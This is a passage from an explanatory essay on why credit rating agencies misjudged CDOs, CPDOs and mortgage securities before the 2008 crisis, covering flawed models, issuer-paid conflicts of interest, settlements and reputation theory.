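The same problem occurred one level up, in CDOs. The agencies' CDO groups judged an RMBS tranche by its letter grade, so two tranches with the same grade counted equally even if investors considered one riskier. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) gives the example of two AA subprime securities, one selling at full price and a riskier one at 95% of it. The agency treats them the same when rating a CDO, so a bank building one has a reason to buy the cheaper security.

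Faltin-Traeger and Mayer checked whether banks did this. They took the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007, which the hedge fund Pershing Square had posted online, and matched them with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. They then counted how many notches S&P downgraded each security between July 2007 and July 2009.

The ratings of securities outside CDOs fell by 3.0 notches on average. Ratings of those inside CDOs fell at least three notches further than those of other securities with the same initial rating. The gap was even larger for securities whose risk CDOs had taken on through credit default swaps.

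Part of the gap arose because CDOs bought the types of security that did worst. Securities from the second half of 2006, for instance, made up about 9% of the whole sample but 16% to 22% of those in CDOs. But after Faltin-Traeger and Mayer allowed for initial yield and many other observable characteristics, downgrades were still 50% to 100% more severe for the securities in CDOs. Banks may have had information that these data do not capture, or they may have ended up with the worst securities simply by seeking high yields.

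In either case, a default rate that was right for the average BBB security would have been too low for the BBB securities in a CDO. Coval and colleagues showed by simulation that small errors of this kind could do great damage.

### Models that treated 2002 as almost impossible

The agencies also failed with the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which banks introduced in 2006. The standard CPDO contained no mortgages. It was built from the debts of investment-grade companies, which the agencies knew best. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) examines how S&P and Moody's rated it.

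A CPDO takes investors' cash, holds it as collateral, and sells credit default swaps on a much larger amount of corporate debt, up to 15 times the cash in the first deal. The fee for this protection, the *spread*, is measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If companies look riskier, spreads rise and the CPDO's existing contracts lose value. The CPDO must then increase its leverage to try to recover the loss, on the assumption that spreads will soon fall. If its value drops to about 10% of the original investment, it closes and investors lose most of their money.

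A CPDO could therefore default without a single company defaulting. An agency rating one needed a model of how far spreads could rise, which its long record of corporate defaults could not provide. S&P assumed that the logarithm of the spread, *S*, moved randomly around a long-run average:

*d* log(*S*) = *κ*(*θ* − log *S*) *dt* + *σ* *dW*

The first term pulls the spread back towards its average, and the second adds random shocks. S&P set the speed of return, *κ*, at 0.4 and the volatility, *σ*, at 0.25 a year. It chose *θ* so that the spread averaged about 40 basis points.

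On 20 March 2007 the spread was 31.6 basis points. Under S&P's assumptions, a spread of 70 six months later would have been about 4.7 standard deviations above the expected level. In simulations by Gordy and Willemann, the chance that the spread would pass 70 within those six months was well below 1 in 100,000. The actual spread reached 73 on 30 July and 144.5 by the following February. The simulated spread never went above 102 in 10 million simulated years.

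Moody's modelled the spread for each corporate grade separately. Gordy and Willemann calculated the probability, as of March 2007, that each spread would reach its November level within eight months. They also estimated what the spreads had been in October 2002, near the end of the previous credit downturn.

| Grade | Spread, October 2002 | Spread, November 2007 | Modelled chance of reaching the 2007 level |
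|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 49 | 63 | 0.002% |
| A | 99 | 54 | 0.024% |
| Baa | 236 | 75 | 100% |

The A spread is the strongest evidence against the model. Under the model, the chance of that spread reaching its November level was about 1 in 4,000, yet investors had seen a spread nearly twice as high five years earlier. In 20 million simulations, the three spreads never reached their November levels together.

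Gordy and Willemann do not report which years the agencies used to set their parameters. The standard CPDOs were based on indexes that began trading only in October 2003 and June 2004, after the 2002 peak. S&P's long-run average of 40 basis points was also close to the low spreads of 2005 and 2006. Using data from a short, quiet period would explain both the low average and the low volatility.

The models also had flaws that more years of data would not have fixed. Even before the crisis, extreme daily changes in spreads were much more common than S&P's model allowed for. Moody's assumed a correlation of only 0.08 between changes in A and Baa spreads, compared with 0.39 in the data for 2001 to 2003 and 0.66 for 2004 to mid-2007.

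In March 2007, the bank UBS arranged a CPDO based only on financial companies, and Moody's gave it its top rating. That rating required a modelled chance of default within a year of less than 1 in 250,000, but the CPDO defaulted eight months later.

Other agencies had noticed the weakness. In April 2007 the smaller agency DBRS reported that reasonable models could support AAA or BBB equally well for the first CPDOs. Fitch concluded that the notes did not deserve even AA. Neither agency had rated the first deals. Their reports show that an analyst could identify the problem with the information available at the time.

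Moody's also made a coding error in its CPDO model. In May 2008 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that senior staff had learned of the error in early 2007. Correct code would have lowered the ratings by up to four notches. According to the newspaper, Moody's fixed the error but made two other changes to its method, including a cap on how volatile spreads could become, and new CPDOs still received Aaa.

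Gordy and Willemann doubt that the error was the main cause of the failure. They removed the caps and, because they could not be sure what the other change was, tried plausible versions of it. They raised the correlations between grades to 0.6 and slowed the return of spreads to their average by four fifths. The three spreads still did not reach their November 2007 levels together in any simulation. The coding error may have raised the ratings by several notches, but the model would have failed to capture the danger even without it.

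The CPDO market was only a few billion dollars, so it contributed little to the crisis. But CPDOs show that the agencies could misjudge a new product even when the underlying companies were familiar.

A longer data window would have helped with CPDOs, but it could make mortgage forecasts worse. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history mixes loans made under different incentives, so a model's estimates can appear more certain even though the relationship behind them has ended. Forecasters need old data to learn how bad a crash can be and recent data to learn how today's lenders behave, and no choice of window fully provides both.

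### Could any model have justified AAA?

Coval and colleagues argued in 2008 that most structured securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates. Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, tries to calculate how much information a AAA rating required and concludes that the agencies probably never had enough.

Suppose an agency considers a group of tranches for AAA, and a share *π* of them will survive. The agency gives AAA to a share *S* of the survivors and a share *F* of the failures. Pollanen calls *S*/*F* the discrimination ratio, Λ. An agency with a Λ of 100 is 100 times as likely to give AAA to a tranche that will survive as to one that will fail.

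Of all the candidates, a share *πS* are survivors with an AAA rating, and (1 − *π*)*F* are failures with an AAA rating. If *τ* is the share of AAA tranches that investors expect to survive, the ratings are reliable enough only if:

*πS* / (*πS* + (1 − *π*)*F*) ≥ *τ*

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *F* replaces *S*/*F* with Λ:

*π*Λ / (*π*Λ + 1 − *π*) ≥ *τ*

Rearranging gives the minimum discrimination that the agency needs:

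Λ ≥ [*τ* / (1 − *τ*)] · [(1 − *π*) / *π*]

The first bracket is the odds of survival that the rating promises, and the second is the odds of failure among the candidates. The table applies the formula to two targets:

| Share of candidates that will survive | Λ needed for 99.9% reliability | Λ needed for 99.99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.50 | 999 | 9,999 |

For example, suppose an agency has 10,000 candidates and must meet the 99.99% target. If 9,900 will survive and the agency gives all of them AAA, it can also give AAA to about one of the 100 that will fail. If only 5,000 will survive, it must reject all 5,000 that will fail. A high grade is therefore much easier to justify when nearly all the candidates are sound, as Pollanen assumes they are for companies that seek AAA.

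The available evidence also limits how high Λ can go. No rating method can have a Λ greater than the highest ratio of how often any given evidence about a tranche occurs among survivors to how often it occurs among failures. Pollanen does not estimate this limit for CDOs. He uses a benchmark of 100, based on how well published credit models perform and on an assumption that their scores follow bell curves. If half the candidates were going to fail, a CDO rating would need a Λ of about 10,000 to meet the 99.99% target, which is 100 times the benchmark.

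The formula follows directly from Bayes' theorem, but the conclusion depends on Pollanen's choice of *π*. He sets it at 0.50, partly because most of the top-rated securities of 2006 were later downgraded. But those tranches failed together in one crash. Suppose that in 2006 there was a 2% chance of a crash within five years, that a crash would make 90% of the tranches fail, and that none would fail otherwise. The expected survival rate would then have been 98.2%, and the required Λ about 180 instead of 10,000. An agency would still have struggled to justify AAA, but mainly because it couldn't rule out a crash that would affect nearly all the tranches at once.

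Besides accepting or rejecting a tranche, an agency can change *π* by demanding a thicker cushion, which makes the tranche more likely to survive. Pollanen acknowledges that this can ease the constraint without any new information. Something like this happened with subprime RMBS, whose AAA tranches lost less than 1%. His result therefore applies to the CDOs that banks issued, not to every possible structured security.

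Another problem is that he counts a tranche as a failure if an agency downgrades it to speculative grade within five years, even if investors lose nothing. Yet he justifies his reliability targets partly with the default rate of AAA companies, even though defaults are much rarer than downgrades. The distinction matters less for ABS CDOs, where investors lost heavily, than for AAA RMBS.

Pollanen's treatment of CLOs is another reason for doubt. Assuming a *π* of 0.40, he calculates that their AAA ratings need nearly 200 times as much discrimination as is available, yet no AAA CLO tranche has defaulted. He argues, fairly, that a clean record from mostly good years proves little, but this doesn't support his assumption that most candidates would fail. The paper is also a single-author preprint, which is a reason to have less confidence in its calibration than in its algebra.

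### How much did each explanation matter?

The agencies rated CLOs with similar models, yet CLOs performed well, which suggests that short data windows and the demands of a AAA rating were not enough to cause a collapse. House prices and subprime lending standards affected mortgage securities far more directly. Lenders also had different incentives in the two markets. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite research which found that arrangements to align incentives had limited the selection of bad loans in corporate securitizations.

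The evidence from Rajan and colleagues suggests that falling house prices and changes in lending were both important causes of the mortgage losses, and they probably made each other worse. Careless lending produced more borrowers who could not pay. While prices rose, many of them could sell their homes, and a lender that foreclosed could recover much of its money. Once prices fell, more borrowers defaulted and lenders lost more on each default. The statistical tests do not measure this interaction, so any exact split between the two causes would be misleading.

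Much less had to go wrong for the CDOs to fail. Losses of 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast could wipe out a CDO built from BBB tranches, and defaults on loans made in 2004 were already 2.3 times what the model fitted to 1997–2000 loans predicted. The comparison is inexact, because defaults are not the same as losses and the agencies' own forecasts differed from that model's. But it suggests that these CDOs had little room for error even before banks filled them with the weakest securities in each grade. The CDO groups also counted diversification twice, which hid how likely the tranches were to fail together.

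Of the four causes of the collapse, the need for unattainable precision seems the least important, because agencies could have demanded thicker cushions against losses or refused to rate the riskiest CDOs AAA. Short calibration windows matter more as a general warning, since the CPDO models treated conditions that had occurred five years earlier as nearly impossible.

An honest agency could have made most of these mistakes, but it would have had reasons to correct some of them sooner. Anyone could run a mortgage model with falling house prices, and the growth of undocumented lending was visible in the loan data. If the *Financial Times* report is right, Moody's also corrected a mistake that had inflated its CPDO ratings and changed its method so that new CPDOs were still rated Aaa, which is hard to explain as honest error.

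## Did payment by issuers bend the ratings?

The bank that put together a CDO chose which agencies would rate it and paid their fees. An agency that demanded too large a cushion against losses could lose the job, so its managers had a reason to accept the AAA tranche the bank wanted. This motive alone is weak evidence that the fees inflated ratings, because an agency can want a client's money and still rate honestly. Better evidence comes from cases where an agency gave a higher rating than its own standards supported.

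Moody's earned $887 million from structured finance in 2006, or 44% of its revenue, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual filing with the SEC. That was more than twice what it earned from rating ordinary companies, which brought in 19%. Coval and colleagues attribute 32% to corporate bonds, but their figure seems to include the 13% earned by the group that rated financial institutions and governments. Structured-finance revenue had grown by 60% in two years and provided more than half of the company's growth in 2006.

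### How a bank could put pressure on an agency

A few banks supplied most of the work. In a sample of deals that SEC staff reviewed during their 2008 examination of the three large agencies, 12 of the 22 banks that arranged subprime RMBS accounted for 80% of those deals, and 11 of the 26 that arranged CDOs of RMBS accounted for 92%. A bank that brings a new deal every few weeks has much more influence over an agency than a company that sells bonds every few years.

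Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a bank obtained a rating. The bank could use the agencies' software for free, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. It then sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to an analytical manager. If an agency took the deal, its analysts and the bank discussed the assumptions, often before the bank had bought all the assets. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

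A deal's prospectus often made the sale conditional on particular grades. The prospectus for Independence III, an ABS CDO, required the senior notes to be rated AAA by S&P and Aaa by Moody's. An analyst who refused the required grade could therefore force the bank to redesign the deal.

Access to the software also meant that banks left no margin for error. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that, according to its manual, S&P's CDO Evaluator showed "excess collateral" and the percentage of assets a bank could remove without losing the rating. Suppose a AAA tranche needs a cushion of 25% to be safe, but the agency's model mistakenly requires only 20%. A bank that cannot see the model might leave 26% to be sure of the rating, and the mistake would do no harm, but a bank with the software would leave 20%, which is too little to make the tranche safe.

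Some bankers threatened to take their business to another agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, quote two former Moody's managers who spoke to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the group that rated ABS CDOs, said he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said underwriters were "more than willing" to threaten to drop an agency to win an argument.

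A bank can gain from this system in two ways. Suppose one agency concludes that 70% of a CDO deserves AAA and another concludes 76%. If the bank hires only the second, that is *ratings shopping*, and the published ratings will be too generous on average even though both agencies reported their honest opinions. If the first agency raises its figure to 76% to keep the job, economists call it *catering*. Disclosing every opinion a bank requests would help investors detect shopping but not catering, because the two agencies would appear to agree.

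### What the agencies said in their defence

Euromoney, a finance magazine, described two standard arguments that payment by issuers did not bias ratings. One was that the agencies kept their analysts out of fee negotiations. The other was that each piece of business brought in too little revenue for any client to be worth a dishonest rating. The magazine called the second argument "increasingly specious", because structured finance by then made up 43% of Moody's revenue. That share does not show how much any one bank paid, but the SEC's figures suggest a few banks brought most of the deals.

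In Moody's 2006 annual report, chief executive Raymond McDaniel told shareholders that long-term success required "an attitude of service" as well as ethics. He acknowledged that some people would find independence and customer focus an odd pairing, and wrote that an independent expert must sometimes give people unwelcome information. His letter shows that Moody's management was thinking about customers, but it doesn't show that analysts changed any ratings.

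The agencies also said that a model's output was only one part of a rating. Their committees considered the CDO manager's experience, the legal documents, and any insurance or hedges. This defence is reasonable, and researchers can test it. If the committees used good information that the models left out, their departures from the models should have made the ratings more accurate.

### Comparing the model with the AAA tranches sold

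Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs that banks issued between 1997 and 2007 from one of the three large agencies, which their later work identifies as S&P. The data included each CDO's *scenario default rate*, the level of losses that the pool should exceed no more often than the agency's standard for a given grade allowed. If the AAA scenario default rate was 37%, the senior tranche needed a 37% cushion, so the model supported an AAA tranche of at most 63% of the pool.

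They then calculated the *adjustment*, the share of the CDO that the agency rated AAA minus the share that its model supported. In the 2009 draft, the model supported a AAA rating for an average of 63% of each CDO, but the agency rated about 75% AAA. The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of adjustments were positive.

| CDOs | AAA share supported by the model | Adjustment | AAA share sold |
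|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the smallest supported share | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the largest supported share | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA share. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if banks wanted roughly the same AAA share in every deal, the gap would be larger where the model supported less. That is still a problem for the agency, because the quality of the pool should have determined the size of the AAA tranche. The correlation between the share the model supported and the share the agency rated AAA was only 0.49.

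The agency's model was not unusual. Griffin and Tang ran a simple Gaussian copula simulation using average figures for each pool, and their results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's.

They also looked for legitimate reasons for the adjustments, such as a more experienced manager, insurance on the senior tranche, a credit line for times of market stress, or more assets behind the securities, but none of these explained them. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) confirm that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected useful information, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others. The agency's judgment seems to have made its ratings less accurate than its model alone.

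Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. According to the draft, 1.4% met the AAA standard. Around 1 April 2007, the agency began to apply the correct standard to most new CDOs, but it kept using the easier one when it reviewed older deals.

The lapse had less effect than the 91.2% figure suggests, because AA is also a very demanding standard. The draft estimates that the lapse added only 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche, while the adjustments added more than four times as much. The published paper concludes that, with both removed, the tranches that investors bought as AAA had on average the level of support appropriate to BBB. The draft estimates the difference in value at about $94 million per CDO, based on the higher yields that investors demanded on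 BBB securities.

Much of the data behind these estimates comes from the first monitoring report on each CDO, which the agency wrote after the sale, so the pool might have changed by then. The supported share also comes from the agency's model of the pool, while the agency used a separate cash-flow analysis to judge how much loss each tranche could bear. A deal with unusually large interest payments might therefore deserve a bigger AAA tranche than the pool model suggests. That could justify some adjustments, but it doesn't explain why larger adjustments led to worse results.

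A comparison within the agency supports the same conclusion. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the assumptions of the staff who rated new CDOs with those of the surveillance department, which monitored the same deals afterwards and had different financial incentives. The staff who rated new deals made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the pool, long gaps between the two groups' reports, and the 2007 market collapse did not explain the difference. CDOs given more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. The surveillance department had therefore produced useful warnings, which the agency largely ignored.

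### Did the agencies match each other's standards?

Ratings shopping and catering imply different results for deals with two ratings. If issuers shop but agencies keep to their standards, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P has met two sets of standards and should perform better than one rated AAA by a single agency. If the agencies cater to issuers, the second rating adds little evidence of quality.

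Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tested this with data on 2,790 CDOs. Both agencies had rated 84.7% of the AAA capital that either rated. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on 96.3% of the capital. Yet AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which would not have happened if the agencies had rated honestly and banks had only chosen which ratings to use.

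The agreement on grades also hid large disagreements about risk. Griffin and colleagues had detailed inputs from both agencies for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions through a single model, the AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5%, whereas the actual AAA tranches were typically identical.

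The agencies used adjustments to narrow the gap between their AAA figures. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its figure upward by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions about the assets supported 10% more AAA than Moody's, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5%. Each agency could tell roughly how the other would rate a deal, because both published their criteria and a banker could pass on one agency's preliminary view to the other.

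Adjustments by both agencies predicted later downgrades. The agency that had originally considered a pool riskier, whether S&P or Moody's, also downgraded the CDO more severely afterwards. Their initial disagreements had contained real information about risk, which the matching grades concealed. An agency could sensibly have moved towards the other's more favourable assumptions if these reflected real strengths that its own model had missed, but the pattern of downgrades counts against that explanation. Griffin and colleagues caution that their regressions only approximate how the two agencies influenced each other.

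Benmelech and Dlugosz seem to have found the opposite about the number of ratings. They studied about 30,000 structured securities, most of them mortgage securities inside CDOs, and counted downgrades up to January 2008. After adjusting for type of security and date of issue, they found that securities with one rating were 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more than one. Among AAA securities, the gap was 13.8 points in one test. This suggests that some issuers had shown investors only the most generous rating.

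Their raw figures show the opposite pattern, with agencies having downgraded 12.8% of securities with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the statistical controls work. Securities with one rating were also rare, making up about 6% of the sample and less than 1% of the CDO tranches in it.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Benmelech and Dlugosz looked mainly at mortgage securities and stopped counting before most of the CDO downgrades. Shopping may have weakened some mortgage ratings, while catering was more common in CDOs. Simple shopping cannot explain most of the failure, because more than 80% of the securities in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample had ratings from two or three agencies.

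One episode does look like ratings shopping. For a time, S&P's model for corporate CDOs assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called this assumption "outdated and implausible", and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated the part of the market that the assumption favoured. In December 2005, after S&P updated its criteria, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible downgrade. S&P had been the only agency to rate 14 of those deals.

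### Large issuers and mortgage securities

If agencies favoured their best customers, large issuers should have received better ratings than their securities deserved. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, tranches from large issuers sold at higher yields than similar tranches from small issuers, whether or not they were rated AAA, which means investors considered them riskier. Their prices also fell further afterwards.

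This fits the theory that agencies were lenient with important clients but doesn't directly prove it. Large issuers could have bought worse loans, and the agencies could have missed the difference without meaning to favor anyone. The higher yields weaken this explanation, because they show that some investors noticed the risk at the time.

In a 2010 study of ratings on subprime and Alt-A mortgage deals, Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery found that rating standards declined between the start of 2005 and mid-2007, once they allowed for the risk of the loans. Deals with many poorly documented loans also did worse than their ratings implied. The ratings still contained useful information, since riskier pools generally received smaller AAA tranches.

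Rating standards could have fallen because issuers pressured the agencies or because the agencies' models didn't account for worsening loans. The timing fits both explanations, since fees were highest in the years when lending deteriorated most. The CDO studies are stronger evidence of issuer pressure because they compare an agency's ratings with the output of its own model.

### What investigators found, and what the agencies admitted

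The SEC's first examination was inconclusive. Its staff reported in July 2008 that the agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals, had not always disclosed important parts of their methods, and had not always managed conflicts of interest properly. In October 2008 Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. In 2009 Griffin and Tang called Sharma's claim largely fair, because a search of more than two million emails had produced only a few embarrassing ones.

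In the most famous email, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half the risk of a deal and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In another message from the SEC's report, which Griffin and colleagues quote, an employee wrote that competing would require "a paradigm shift in thinking". These messages show that some staff were unhappy or worried about market share, but not how often anyone changed a rating.

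The 2011 report by the Senate's investigations subcommittee made a stronger case. Its staff concluded that competition for business had affected ratings, and that both Moody's and S&P had been slow to act on better models. The two agencies revised their mortgage models in 2006 but did not use the new versions to retest securities they had already rated. Retesting would have been expensive and led to downgrades of deals their clients had recently sold.

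Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, testified that S&P had earlier postponed a version of its LEVELS model built on data from many more loans because the company would not provide enough staff and money. This failure is less dramatic than changing a grade for a client, but it could have affected far more ratings, because an agency that underfunds its model can overstate the quality of everything it rates even if it is honest in each case.

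The US government later reached settlements with both companies. In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In a signed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about updating its models. It had previously described its ratings as independent of such concerns. S&P did not admit breaking the law.

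Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay about $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had departed from its published standards when it rated some of these securities, and that it had not told the market generally that it was using an easier standard for some Aaa ratings. But it did not admit to violating any law.

A company may settle to avoid an expensive trial, so the size of a payment is weak evidence of guilt. The agreed facts are better evidence, because each company accepted them after years of denying any wrongdoing. S&P admitted that business concerns had influenced its methods, while Moody's admitted that it had departed from its standards without disclosing it. Neither company accepted that payment by issuers had caused the collapse.

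### Issuers paid for corporate ratings too

Companies had also been paying for their ratings since the 1970s, yet the corporate default record held up, including through 2008. If payment by issuers corrupts ratings, it is fair to ask why it did so little damage to corporate ratings.

S&P's switch to charging issuers is a good test because Moody's had already made the change and can serve as a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from generous ratings.

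Payment therefore seems to have raised corporate ratings as well. But the study compares one agency's grades with another's, so it cannot show that S&P's new ratings were wrong, since its earlier ones might have been too strict. A modest general increase in ratings would also have largely preserved the order of companies, which is what the agencies' Gini ratio measures.

Later studies compared the large agencies with smaller ones that investors pay. Griffin and colleagues cite two of these studies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and less timely, and Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that ratings from Egan-Jones, which charges investors, were better. Griffin and colleagues also cite Xia, who found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when Egan-Jones competed with it. Becker and Milbourn, however, found that the quality of corporate ratings at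 Moody's and S&P fell when those agencies faced more competition from Fitch, which issuers also pay. The effect of competition seems to depend on whether issuers or investors pay the competing agency.

These comparisons have limits. An investor-paid agency may react faster because its customers want quick warnings, while the large agencies deliberately avoid frequent changes. Investors can also have reasons to want high ratings, such as when their rules limit them to investment-grade bonds. Still, the studies are consistent with the evidence from the 1970s that issuer payment has some effect on corporate ratings.

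The effect was probably larger in structured finance because a bank can quickly redesign a CDO to suit an agency's model, while a company cannot redesign its business. An agency can help the bank by letting it sell a further 12% of the pool as AAA, whereas one extra notch on a company's rating usually implies only a small difference in default risk. Companies also publish accounts that outsiders can use to check a rating, but much of the information about CDOs was private. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund found that rating inflation increased with the revenue agencies earned from each type of security.

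CLOs still support the objection, because banks paid for their ratings too. In Griffin and Tang's sample of 393 CLOs and 373 ABS CDOs, the agencies had downgraded 30.0% of the CLOs' AAA tranches by July 2009, compared with 78.6% of the ABS CDOs' AAA tranches. AAA subprime RMBS also did far better than ABS CDOs, although large banks had paid for those ratings as well. Issuers paid for ratings in all these markets, so payment by issuers cannot by itself explain why ABS CDOs failed so much more badly than the rest.

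### How much of the error came from payment?

Applying two possible levels of pool loss to Griffin and Tang's average AAA tranche sizes gives a rough idea of how much the adjustments mattered. A 30% loss would be a very bad result, and 65% is about what Cordell and colleagues projected for ABS CDOs as a whole.

| How the agency set the AAA tranche | AAA share | Cushion | AAA loss if the pool loses 30% | AAA loss if the pool loses 65% |
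|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it actually did | 75% | 25% | 7% | 53% |
| Without the adjustments | 63% | 37% | 0% | 44% |
| Without the adjustments and with the correct AAA standard | 60% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

If the pools had lost 30%, the agency's departures from its own rules would have accounted for the whole loss on AAA tranches. With losses of 65%, following the rules would have reduced the AAA loss rate from 53% to 42%, or by about a fifth. The other four fifths arose because the model did not allow for losses nearly as large as those that occurred. Following the rules would have shifted some losses to investors in lower tranches, but they would have known that they were taking more risk.

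The estimate of a fifth could be too high or too low. It assumes that every CDO lost the same share of its pool, and it uses averages for all types of CDO rather than ABS CDOs alone. It also attributes every unexplained adjustment to business pressure, although some may have come from habit or poor judgment.

The larger uncertainty is how far money influenced the models themselves, which the calculation takes as given. The agencies delayed improvements, did not retest old deals, and kept the low correlation assumption that, by one insider's account, made mezzanine ABS CDOs profitable. Investigating that assumption could have ended a profitable line of business. MacKenzie's account of the division between mortgage and CDO analysts shows that the mistake could have arisen without a financial motive, but a company that earned less from the mistake would have had more reason to look for it.

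## Why did neither reputation nor investors' caution stop it?

The agencies argued that their need to protect their reputations kept them honest even though issuers paid them. Issuers buy ratings only because investors trust them, and Moody's and S&P had spent decades earning that trust, so inflating a rating would risk the whole business for one fee. Darcy writes in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* that the prevailing view before the crisis was that payment by issuers had not compromised the agencies. The corporate default record gave people good reason to hold that view.

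Investors were supposed to be a second safeguard. Professional buyers could have refused securities they did not understand, or demanded a higher yield.

### When leniency pays

The reputation argument depends on the size of three quantities. Let *G* be what an agency gains by being lenient, *q* the chance that investors find out, and *V* the value of the business it would then lose. Leniency pays if:

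*G* > *q* × *V*

The agencies stressed that *V* was enormous, but that is not enough to discipline them if *G* is also large or *q* is very small. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) concentrate on *G* in *Rating the raters*. They show that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year and would lose future business worth $1 billion if investors caught it inflating ratings. If it is strict, banks will take half of their complex deals elsewhere this year. When complex products bring in 10% of its income, leniency gains the agency $5 million. When they bring in 60%, the gain is $30 million. The share at which leniency starts to pay depends on the chance of being caught:

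| Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Leniency pays if complex products exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 20% of income |
| 2% | $20 million | 40% of income |
| 5% | $50 million | never |

This example shows how an agency could be honest for decades and then stop without any change in its character or owners. Its numbers are invented, so they don't prove that Moody's, which got 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured finance, had passed the threshold.

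*Rating the raters* models a market in which investors cannot tell an agency committed to honesty from one that is honest only while honesty is profitable. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry* that a better reputation lets the agency charge more for a high rating, which raises the reward for selling an undeserved one. In the model, if complex products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency is sometimes lax whatever its reputation, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A long clean record in such a market is weaker evidence about the next rating than it seems.

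As evidence, Mathis and colleagues report that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over about eight years. Either leniency or an honest belief that rising house prices had made mortgages safer would produce that trend.

### The chance of being caught

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) examines *q* more closely. In its model, an agency privately finds either good or bad signs about a security and decides what to report. If it reports good after seeing bad signs, investors can punish it only if the security later defaults. The chance of being caught is therefore the chance that the bad signs were right, multiplied by the chance that a bad security defaults.

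Suppose the signs that a security is bad are right 90% of the time, a bad security defaults 20% of the time, and the agency would lose $10 million of future profit if caught. The expected cost of lying is 90% × 20% × $10 million, or $1.8 million, so a $1 million fee is too small to justify it. In a boom, when struggling borrowers can refinance, perhaps only 5% of bad securities default. The expected cost then falls to $450,000, which is less than the fee, so lying becomes profitable.

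Reputation therefore restrains an agency least during a boom, when the worst securities are being created. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro make the same point in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, with a wider set of causes that includes competition for analysts. Investors interviewed by the Committee on the Global Financial System had noticed that the agencies often lost trained staff to the investment banks, and thought that experience levels had fallen.

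Bolton and colleagues also divide investors into two groups. Sophisticated investors understand the conflict of interest and discount the rating. Trusting investors believe it, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay depends little on how the investment performs. When an agency inflates its ratings, issuers raise their prices and sell only to the trusting group. Sophisticated investors protect themselves by not buying, but this does not stop the sale. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for an inflated rating.

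A second agency does not necessarily help. Investors get another opinion, but issuers can shop between agencies for a better rating, and each agency probably has less future profit to protect than a monopolist would. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a wide range of conditions, investors' money is allocated less efficiently with two agencies than with one.

Bolton and colleagues' model assumes that after a default investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake. This assumption, which they call somewhat extreme, favors the reputation argument. In practice the two look alike, especially when everyone has made the same mistake. The investors whom the committee interviewed criticized the agencies' methods and resources, but were generally reluctant to blame them for not foreseeing the crisis, because so many others had missed it too. An agency that expects this reaction has less to fear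 from a mistake if others make it too.

Losing reputation does not always make an agency stricter. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied securities backed by commercial mortgages, where a procedural mistake had shut S&P out of much of the market. S&P then eased its standards compared with other agencies and, at the same time, won back some of the lost deals, though the timing does not prove that leniency brought the business back.

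### How honest ratings can add up to a biased record

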